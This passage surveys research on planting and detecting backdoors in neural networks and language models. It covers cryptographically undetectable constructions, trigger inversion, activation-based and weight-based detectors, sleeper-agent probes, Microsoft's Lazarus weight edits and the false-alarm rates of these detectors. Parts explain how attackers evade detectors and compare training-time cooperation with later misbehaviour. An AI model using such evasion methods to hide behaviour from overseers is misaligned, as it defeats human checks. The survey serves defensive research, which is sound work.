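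Honest g's form a round cloud when plotted as points. The attacker's form a cloud cut into thin parallel slices, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The gaps between the slices show up when the points are measured along s, but a user does not know s, and the cloud has as many dimensions as the input has numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient way to tell the two clouds apart would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. This result covers almost every network the attacker's procedure produces, whereas Wurm's theorem about patches concerned only the hardest networks of each size.

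The attacker runs the client's algorithm on the client's training data and tampers only with the random number generator. A client who checked every other step would still receive a backdoored network, even if she had asked for a training method that makes the final layer robust to small alterations. No efficient test could then distinguish a robust classifier from one in which every input has a nearby triggered version.

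The backdoor in this construction is replicable. The trigger is always s, so anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a layer of random ReLU units, based on a different hardness assumption.

### How far this is from an ordinary network

The white-box proof covers networks with a single layer of random features, which nobody uses to recognise photographs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, because that distribution defines what a network without a backdoor looks like. In an ordinary deep network, training changes every layer, and no formula describes the resulting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable backdoor planted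 in the starting weights could survive such training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe another weakness of the random-feature backdoor, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. An efficient attacker without the secret s can find adversarial examples at least as strong as those that s provides. The backdoor is well hidden, but it gives its owner little that others could not get by exploiting the network's natural flaws.

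Bogdanov and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a secret z in certain deep networks such that adding z to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. Without z, no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs with outputs that close. The result holds when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Unlike the other backdoors discussed here, this one keeps the output the same when it should change. Someone could use it to make an item on a blocklist look like a harmless one.

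If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even a detector with unlimited time can beat random guessing at finding this backdoor by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, which is not negligible, so the guarantee is strong only when the compression is more drastic than this.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, worked with networks closer to those in common use, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer trained to classify images. They strengthened the weights near the output along a direction that already separated one class from another, then searched for a pattern that pushes images along this direction. The attack had a high success rate and hardly affected clean accuracy. They argue that the strengthened direction looks like one that training might have produced,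 but they only conjecture that no efficient detector can find it. They also criticise the proof in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which extends the theory to trained classifiers. That proof compares the backdoored weights with honest weights plus random noise, but a user may expect the weights exactly as training left them.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) show how to backdoor a network trained by any method, by adding a step after training. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their networks before release to protect trade secrets or private training data. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions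 of two equal-sized programs that give the same output on every input. If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, the attacker can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the attack to language models. The attacker cannot adjust the last digits of a sentence, so the attack uses steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, since indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for real networks. The result also depends on honest developers obfuscating their models, because otherwise an obfuscated network would itself be suspicious.

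### Which kinds of model can be defended

Someone who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game played with a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
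2. Chance picks the trigger, a single input x* drawn from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function. The trigger has to be chosen at random because otherwise the attacker could choose two functions that differ at one input and call either the honest one, and the defender could not tell which answer was wrong.

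With unlimited computing time, the defender can succeed almost always if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. She labels a random sample of ordinary inputs with the function she received, learns a new function from that sample, and uses it to label the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority label differs from the one given by the function she received, she rejects the input.

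The rarity of triggered inputs, which keeps them out of a validation set, helps the defender here. If ε is one in a million, she can use samples of about 200,000 inputs, and at least four samples in five will contain no input on which f and f* differ. A function learned from such a sample is unaffected by the backdoor. If the function class has a VC dimension of 1,000, the proof by Christiano and colleagues limits her failure rate to about 1.5%. But a class of neural networks with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions, and the proof then gives no useful limit.

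The general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, and sometimes also when defending is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf ten questions deep receives one input in 1,024. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf in the original tree or the backdoored one, and random inputs seldom reach deep leaves in a small original tree, so the defender only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes.

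No efficient defence against backdoors works for general polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the honest function's output looks random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker "punctures" the key so that it works everywhere except at the trigger input x*, stores a wrong answer for x* in the program, and obfuscates the program. The defender can run the program and read its code, but cannot tell the wrong answer at x* from the right one because both look random.

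Christiano and colleagues chose this problem as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates when it detects signs of training and misbehaves otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because such a system's trigger would not be chosen at random. A defence that learns a new function is also less reassuring for such a system, because a similar learning process may have caused the problem. They prefer defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, such as the depth check.

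### A statistical limit on universal detectors

The cryptographic results limit what a detector can do in a reasonable time. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask what unlimited time could achieve. Their attacker only poisons data, replacing a share of the N training examples with examples from another distribution. The detector must decide whether this happened, in a setting where both possibilities are equally likely, so guessing is wrong half the time. They consider four types of detector:

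| Detector | Information it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | the trained model and M extra clean examples |
| Type 1 | the training set and M extra clean examples |
| Type 2 | the training set and the exact distribution of clean examples |
| Type 3 | the training set and the exact distributions of clean and poisoned examples |

A user with a downloaded model and a validation set has the same information as a Type 0 detector. Each detector in the table can do everything the one above it can, because someone with the training set can train the model, and someone with the clean distribution can generate clean examples. Any limit on what a Type 2 detector can do therefore also applies to Types 0 and 1.

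Theorem 1 gives such a limit for universal detectors, which must keep their error at or below α for every permitted pair of clean and poisoned distributions. Pichler and colleagues permit only pairs that are easy to tell apart once both are known, with an overlap of at most β. If K is the number of possible examples, the training set must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (βK − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) )

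For large K, this is about √(βK · ln(1/(2α))). If K is infinite and the overlap may be above zero, no finite N is enough unless α is ½. In that case, every detector of Type 0, 1 or 2 does no better than random guessing against some combination of clean data and poison.

A special case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose all K examples are equally common in clean data, and the attacker draws the whole training set from a random pool of βK of them. The detector has access to the clean distribution but not the pool, so the poisoned set looks just like a clean one until some example appears twice. Repeats become likely once N reaches about the square root of the pool's size, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include a shared birthday, even with 365 possible days.

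Enlarging the validation set cannot get around the theorem. The formula for the limit does not include M, the number of extra clean examples. The limit applies even to a Type 2 detector, which has access to the exact clean distribution, and that is more information than any number of clean examples could provide.

Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum N for several well-known datasets, with an error of 10% and an overlap of 0.001:

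| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum training examples |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (traffic signs) | 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ | 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁸ | 10¹⁸¹²⁵² |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
| MNIST in pure black and white | 10²³⁶ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| Adult (census records) | 10²² | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10¹⁴ | 10⁵ |
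| Iris (flower measurements) | 10⁶ | 10¹ |

The real MNIST training set has 60,000 images. Only for tiny tables of data such as Iris does the requirement come within reach.

These numbers are less discouraging than they look, because they apply to a detector that must handle any kind of clean data, including images of pure noise, and any kind of poison. The definition doesn't require the poison to create a working trigger. In the case with the random pool, the poisoned examples could all have correct labels, and the resulting model might be harmless.

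The theorem does not apply to a detector designed for known kinds of backdoor, because such a detector has to recognise only the distributions that those backdoors produce. A detector for small fixed patches, for example, does not need to catch other triggers. Pichler and colleagues agree that detection can work in such cases, and conclude that detectors must be "adversary-aware". They also complain that most papers on defences test only backdoored models and do not report how often the method flags a clean one.

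A defense that relies on known attacks can miss one designed to evade it. In an example with points in a plane, a detector measures each point along one direction and checks whether the measurements follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the direction moves half of the 150 training points and reverses their labels so that the measurements still look normal. This shifts the classifier's boundary, but the detector finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24). A different detector might well catch this attack, but the attacker could then adapt to that one.

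### Defences that do not look for the backdoor

A client can try to prevent tampering instead of detecting it. With cryptographic proofs, a provider can show that it ran a given program on given data, and the client can check the proof with much less work than training takes. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since their random-feature backdoor only requires tampering with those. The client could supply these numbers herself, the provider could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together. If each server commits to a random bit before seeing the others' bits, and they publish only whether the sum is odd or even, the result is random as long as one server is honest.

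Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only a client who knows which algorithm and data she wants but lacks the hardware to train the model. If she relies on the provider's expertise to choose them, a valid proof shows only that the provider used the algorithm and data it chose. And if the data are already poisoned, the model will learn the backdoor even if the provider trains it honestly.

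A user who already has a finished model can smooth it. Instead of taking the model's output for x, she adds random noise to x many times and averages the outputs. Take a model B with outputs between −1 and 1, and let S be the smoothed version with noise of standard deviation σ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ e√2 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ

where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the change from x to x′ and e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for every B, however maliciously someone built it, so a sufficiently small trigger can hardly change the output.

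The difficulty is the size of the trigger. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning nine black pixels white is a change of length 3. To guarantee that this change moves the output by no more than 0.25, the user would need noise with a standard deviation σ of 46 times the range from black to white, which would make any picture unrecognisable. The theorem also bounds the loss of accuracy, but the bound grows with σ and holds only if the true answer changes slowly from one input to the next. The user can still measure the smoothed model's accuracy on her validation set.

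An attacker who knows the noise level σ can choose a larger trigger or, in the signature construction, add an error-correcting code so that the check still works on noisy inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of smoothing, which gives the right answer for x only if the model is right about most inputs near x. A malicious trainer can make the model wrong about the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, and the average is then wrong too.

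*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proposes querying the model far from the suspicious input. The idea goes back to work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. This works without finding out which inputs the program gets wrong, and the paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

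The same approach works for a model that predicts a number when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. The user picks two random points on a straight line with the suspicious input x*, chosen so that each point by itself is an ordinary random input. She runs the model on both points and uses the line through its two answers to estimate the value at x*. She repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates. Because she never runs the model on x* itself, a trigger in x* cannot affect the model's answers. She needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the dimension of the input.

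However, the method magnifies small errors because, in many dimensions, the two random points usually lie close together and far from x*. A slight error at either point tilts the line and causes a large error at x*. With 50 input numbers, the basic version requires a model that is usually accurate to within a thousandth of the error the user will accept in the final result.

For some functions of binary inputs, such as shallow decision trees, the user can build an entire clean model. She queries the suspicious model only to learn which combinations of input bits matter, then estimates their importance from her own labelled examples. A backdoor that affects few inputs cannot hide the combinations that matter, so the attacker has practically no influence on the new model.

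*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* makes almost the opposite assumptions to those of Christiano and colleagues. Here the attacker may choose the suspicious input but has no control over the data, whereas in the defendability game the attacker chooses the data and the input is random. The user only needs to know that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, which she can check with a validation set. She must assume, however, that the true answers have a simple structure and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Photographs meet neither condition, and the paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work for real models.

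## Checks that look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

For real networks, people rely on checks without guarantees. A backdoor usually has side effects, such as making it unusually easy to push inputs toward one label or leaving a group of odd examples in the training data, and each check looks for one of them. Which checks a user can run depends on whether she has the finished model, the training data, the original weights or the inputs the model receives in use.

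### Trigger inversion

If one small patch makes a model give every image the same label, a user can search for that patch without knowing what it looks like. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to test whole models for backdoors. The user needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images.

She begins by picking a label t and supposing that it is the attacker's target. A candidate trigger has a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Adding it to an image x produces

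x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

This is the usual recipe for patches and overlays, except that the transparency can differ from pixel to pixel. Over the clean images, the search then minimises

L(F(x′), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the network F gives the altered images the label t. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger replaces. The program adjusts λ during the search to find the smallest trigger that works on more than 99% of the images. Because the mask and pattern can vary continuously, gradient descent can improve all the pixels together.

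This search finds something for every label, even in a clean network, because a large enough patch can simply cover the image with a picture of a 3. The user therefore repeats it for each label and compares the sizes of the results. Wang and colleagues calculate an anomaly index,

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label is suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

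Suppose the smallest patches for ten digits have sizes of 12, 80, 85, 88, 90, 92, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 91 and the MAD is 7.5, so the patch of 12 pixels has an index of about 7.1. The patch of 80 pixels has an index of only 1.0.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces, and the index was above 3 in all six. In the digit network, the planted trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found 12 pixels in the same corner. A network that recognised 1,283 people took 5.2 hours to check, at 14.6 seconds per label. Stopping the unpromising searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours. The full test found the right target in that network but also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

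A recovered patch can also help repair the network. Wang and colleagues briefly trained each of their six networks on clean images, adding the patch to some images but keeping the correct labels. This reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in every network. Training on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four networks backdoored through poisoned data, much as one would expect from the toy network.

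### Backdoors that inversion misses

The outlier test works only if the trigger is small compared with the patches that other labels need. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square used as the trigger for the road-sign network, which takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. The test no longer detected the trigger once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for the network that recognizes ten digits and 39% for the one that recognizes 1,283 faces. When a network has more classes, forcing a label that has no backdoor takes a larger patch, so a larger trigger can still be unusually small.

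A later comparison fits this explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) lists how several defences performed on a public collection of backdoored image networks. On a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, *Neural Cleanse* had no effect on five of the seven attacks. Those five use overlays, warps and other changes that cover the whole image. It did much better on the datasets with more classes.

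An attacker can also plant separate triggers for many labels, so that small patches no longer stand out. The outlier test became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 road-sign labels had their own trigger. But the search still recovered the correct patch for each of those labels, and a user who looked at the patches might have noticed the backdoors.

All-to-all relabelling defeats the search. If a trigger turns each digit into the next one, it turns 3s into 4s but not 7s into 4s, so a search for a patch that makes every image a 4 will miss it. The alternative is to search separately for each pair of a true class and a target class. This worked for Wang and colleagues in a digit network with one backdoored pair. All-to-all relabelling affects only ten of the 90 possible pairs of digits, so those pairs could still stand out. With 1,283 faces, however, there are over 1.6 million pairs,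 and searching them all would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggest a faster scheme that splits the classes into groups, but they did not test it.

If an untargeted backdoor scatters its errors, even a search by pairs has no consistent target to find. The user could instead look for the smallest patch that causes any error. Since this would give her only one patch for the whole network, she would need clean networks of the same kind to know what size is normal. A small patch would still not prove tampering, because Pham and Sun found working patches in a network that nobody had backdoored.

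### Other triggers for the same backdoor

The patch a search finds can differ a lot from the planted trigger. Two of the face networks in *Neural Cleanse* had triggers of about 3,500 pixels, but the search found patches of 311 and 574 pixels, in other parts of the image, that worked just as well.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that many different alterations to an image can have the same internal effect as the planted trigger, because a network condenses the image into a much shorter list of internal numbers. To find such alterations, they calculated the average difference between the internal numbers of clean and triggered images. For each image, they then searched for an alteration that moved its internal numbers in this direction and made the target label more likely, without changing any pixel by more than about an eighth of its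 range.

The tests covered 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack. The new alterations succeeded on 63% to 100% of images, and in 19 of the 24 combinations they worked more often than the planted trigger. Such alterations also worked on repaired networks. On small photographs, one repair method reduced the planted trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alterations optimised for the repaired network still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. A user who confirms that a known trigger has stopped working may therefore still have a network with a backdoor.

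It is less clear how much of this success comes from the backdoor. Alterations designed for one image can fool clean networks too, so a high success rate alone does not show that an alteration uses the backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this, and included the internal direction in the search for that reason. But this direction leads towards the target class, so it may partly reflect how the network labels ordinary images of that class. A single new patch that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, and they leave that for future work.

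The result is encouraging for detection because the user can discover a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact trigger. She still has to search for one target label at a time, because when Abad and colleagues altered images to cause any error, the attacker's label was among the least common results.

### Odd groups in the training data

A user who trained the model herself has the poisoned examples in her training data. In a digit classifier where the attacker's target label is 0, the examples labelled 0 include real zeros and other digits with a trigger. The network learns to label the real zeros by their shape and the other digits by the trigger, so its activations usually differ between the two groups.

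Activation clustering sorts all the examples with one label into two groups by the similarity of their activations. A small, clearly separate group is suspicious. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction along which the activations for one label vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it. With either method, the user can retrain on the remaining examples.

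A short calculation shows when the second method should work. Suppose the genuine examples vary by one standard deviation in every direction, and the trigger shifts the poisoned ones by A standard deviations in one direction. If the poisoned examples make up a share ε of the label, the variance in that direction is

1 + ε(1 − ε)A²

compared with 1 in every other direction. Take a label with 5,000 genuine examples and let A be 10. Adding 250 poisoned images makes ε about 4.8% and the variance 5.5, which is easy to see. With only five poisoned images, the number that Feng and colleagues' attack would need in a training set of 50,000, the variance is 1.1. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a difference that small would probably get lost. An attacker who spreads 250 poisoned images evenly over ten such labels reduces the variance to about 1.5 in each.

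These methods need the training data, so they don't help a user who has only the finished model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that they also fail if the attacker wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, because the training data then contain nothing to find. An attacker who runs the training can also train the model so that the difference in activations is hidden. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes language models trained to have the same activations on poisoned prompts as a clean model.

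### Units that are silent on clean data

A user who has a finished model and some clean data can look for units that do nothing on ordinary inputs. In a method called fine-pruning, she runs the clean data through the network, removes the least active units, and trains the rest a little further to repair any damage. In the toy network, fine-pruning would first remove the unit attached to the corner pixel, because that unit outputs zero on every clean image. She would not learn from this whether the network had contained a backdoor.

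In real networks, the units that operate a backdoor are harder to isolate. When Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their road-sign network, accuracy dropped rapidly. They also tried pruning the units that reacted most strongly to the recovered trigger. The top 1% of units in the second-to-last layer were enough to operate the backdoor, but they had to remove close to 30% to disable it, because other units could take over. This lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead disabled the backdoor with a loss of less than one point, but a user without the trigger could not have made this comparison.

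Some units that detect a trigger may also be active on clean data, such as those that respond to the sunglasses and other everyday objects that Wenger and colleagues used as triggers. Removing the units that are inactive on clean data could leave these backdoors in place.

### Comparing a new input with trusted ones

A user can also check for suspicious inputs as they arrive. Lyons Keenan and colleagues developed a method that compares how the model handles a new input with how it handles inputs the user trusts.

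The check makes many copies of the model with slightly different weights, keeping the loss on the trusted inputs low. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The user does not know the new input's correct label, so the check uses the label that the original model gave it. It then measures how closely the new input's loss rises and falls with the trusted inputs' losses across the copies, and treats a low correlation as suspicious.

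The toy network shows why this can work. Its trigger detector affects the score for 0 through a weight K. Changing K changes the loss on triggered images but not on clean ones, so some of the variation in a triggered image's loss doesn't appear in the losses of the trusted images. More generally, a backdoor has to depend on weights that can change without harming clean accuracy, or a validation set might expose it.

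Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared defences for image networks with a score equal to

(reduction in attack success rate − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best new check for single inputs averaged 0.93. The best older method, which mixes a suspicious image with clean ones, averaged 0.83, and *Neural Cleanse* averaged 0.77. The new check can reach 0.97 if it has all the inputs at once and can group similar ones. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the score for single inputs was only 0.63, perhaps partly because the weaker attacks left less to prevent.

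A defence that reduced the attack success rate by 95 points would score 0.93 despite also reducing clean accuracy by nine points. The scores for checks on single inputs are based on the best possible threshold for rejecting an input, which the researchers could choose because they knew which inputs had the trigger.

For language models, the score is the probability that a random triggered prompt ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. The new check scored 0.98 on this backdoor, compared with 0.76 for the best of four methods that examine activations. On a model trained to hide the trigger's effect on its activations, the new check scored 1.00 and the best of the other methods scored 0.91.

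The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. The check takes much more computation than reading activations once, and the user needs examples where she trusts both the model's answer and how the model reached it. Because the check evaluates inputs, she can't use it to decide whether to accept a model before anyone has used the trigger.

### Searching a language model for its trigger

Trigger inversion is harder for language models, which have no short list of labels to try as targets, so a user must first guess what the hidden behaviour might be. Words are also discrete, so she cannot adjust a trigger phrase in small continuous steps as she can an image patch.

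*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews earlier attempts. In a public competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of triggers, little better than trying random sentences. Among detectors that run the model, the best found 36 of 41 backdoored models without flagging a clean one. It relies on a trigger's tendency to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt.

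A user who knows the hidden behaviour may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the known bad behaviour, then tried to work out which concept each change represented. This method found the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests detection methods on many kinds of attack and concludes that some can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. A flag may be enough reason to reject a model, but it does not give the user a trigger to test.

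Another approach uses a probe, a simple classifier that usually computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. The weights define a direction. Anthropic's 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* proposed building this direction from general questions, without examples of the trigger. If activations on triggered prompts lie unusually far along that direction, the user can detect the backdoor when it becomes active.

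In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same idea to switch backdoors off. They took 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters and pushed the models' activations along a direction built from six questions in Anthropic's post. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not have the trigger.

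The result does not contradict Anthropic's, because a direction can be good for detecting a backdoor even if pushing the model's activations along it does not disable the backdoor. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage such pushes do to a model's written answers, so anyone who tries this kind of repair would also need to read some of the model's longer answers.

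### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method checks for a backdoor without running the suspect model. It is for models fine-tuned from a known base model, and it requires the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix of weights in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a particular token when it arrives at that layer, which the user can measure on the base model. The length of the product,

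‖ΔW·x‖

shows how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. If the model learned to watch for the word "ledger", this number should be unusually large for "ledger".

The raw measure mostly reflects properties of the base model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each token's score with the same token's scores in the clean models, measuring the difference in standard deviations. It does this for several early layers, keeps each token's highest result, and reports the top token that is a word or part of a word.

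For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. However, these 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, and all had the same hidden behaviour of agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. The models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and according to Khilar, earlier methods that classify models by their weights became much less accurate as models grew.

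An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained models whose backdoors lay outside the layers that the method reads, and disguised those layers to look normally trained. The method found the trigger in none of 16 models. With one of the two disguises, the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also trained models with a penalty on the measure that the method uses. The method failed on both triggers tested, and the penalty did not weaken the attack.

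Finding the trigger's trace also doesn't locate the part of the network that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A user can therefore get a word to test from the method, but not a list of weights to repair.

### "Lazarus" and the original weights

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft developed the Lazarus technique, which creates a backdoor by editing the weights of a few dormant neurons. A backdoor made this way leaves a different kind of evidence. *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

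The edited models did reasonably well on ordinary tests. The Hacker News reports that one model's pass rate on a benchmark of terminal tasks fell from 46.6% to 42.1%. Someone with both versions might question the drop, but a user with only the edited one would have no reason to. In one test, the attacker's command also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. A tester who read every command would need about 2,100 such sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it.

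Zeng and colleagues then looked for the edits in the weights, without comparing them to the original models. They had 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. First they gave each model to an AI agent, which could examine and run it for up to two hours. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and reached no verdict on the rest, but it also reached no verdict on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a verdict on more of the edited models, but it identified only 56% of these and wrongly called 41% of these clean.

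They also built an automatic detector that uses five measurements of the neurons in the last layer of the type that Lazarus edits, such as whether one neuron's weights are unusually large. It detected 32 of 35 edited models held out of its training. However, three of the five measurements were based on their knowledge of how Lazarus works, and they tested the detector only on the kind of weight edit it was trained on.

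Comparing the model's weights with the original weights is a stronger check. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires it. If a supplier claims to have changed nothing, a checksum from the original developer will reveal any edit. If the supplier fine-tuned the model, most weights will differ slightly, and the user can look for a few neurons that changed a lot. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a similar comparison to find the neurons behind hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors, in fine-tuned models.

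The comparison requires a trustworthy original. If the attacker poisoned the original's training data, the original has the backdoor too, and a comparison will show no difference. Other models differ from their originals by design. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone altered them to stop them from refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models.

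Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of a model's origin and later changes. These let a user verify who signed a model and whether anyone has altered it since. The user still has to trust the signer, because a valid signature does not show that the model was safe when signed.

### Clean models that fail the check

A check that flags every model will catch every backdoor, so its success rate means little without its rate of false alarms. Most papers on defences leave this rate out, as Pichler and colleagues complain. The studies above do report it for several of their checks, but some tested very few clean models. The last column gives the highest false-alarm rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, if the clean models are a random sample of those a user might meet:

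| Check | Clean models tested | Flagged | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (Wang and colleagues) | 5 | 0 | 45% |
| Weights compared with clean versions (Khilar) | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| Automatic detector for Lazarus (Zeng and colleagues) | 31 | 3 | 23% |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 (Zeng and colleagues) | 103 | 2 | 6% |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | 103 | 1 | 5% |

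Small differences in training can also cause a check to flag a clean model. An earlier version of Khilar's test flagged two of the six clean models because training had changed their weights by a different amount than it had changed the weights of the comparison models. Adjusting for the overall size of the change removed both false alarms.

Even a modest false-alarm rate is a problem when backdoors are rare. The detector for Lazarus flagged 9.7% of clean models. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a sharing platform contained such an edit. Among 10,000 models, the detector would catch about nine of the ten edited ones and flag about 970 clean ones. Over 99% of its alarms would be false, so the platform could not reasonably remove every flagged model.

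Checks on single inputs have the same problem with false alarms, on a larger scale. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5% of trusted inputs would fail. A service that handles a million clean inputs a day would then get about 50,000 false alarms. They propose screening all inputs with a check that needs less computation and applying their own only to the inputs it flags. This should also remove many of the false alarms if the two checks tend to make different mistakes.
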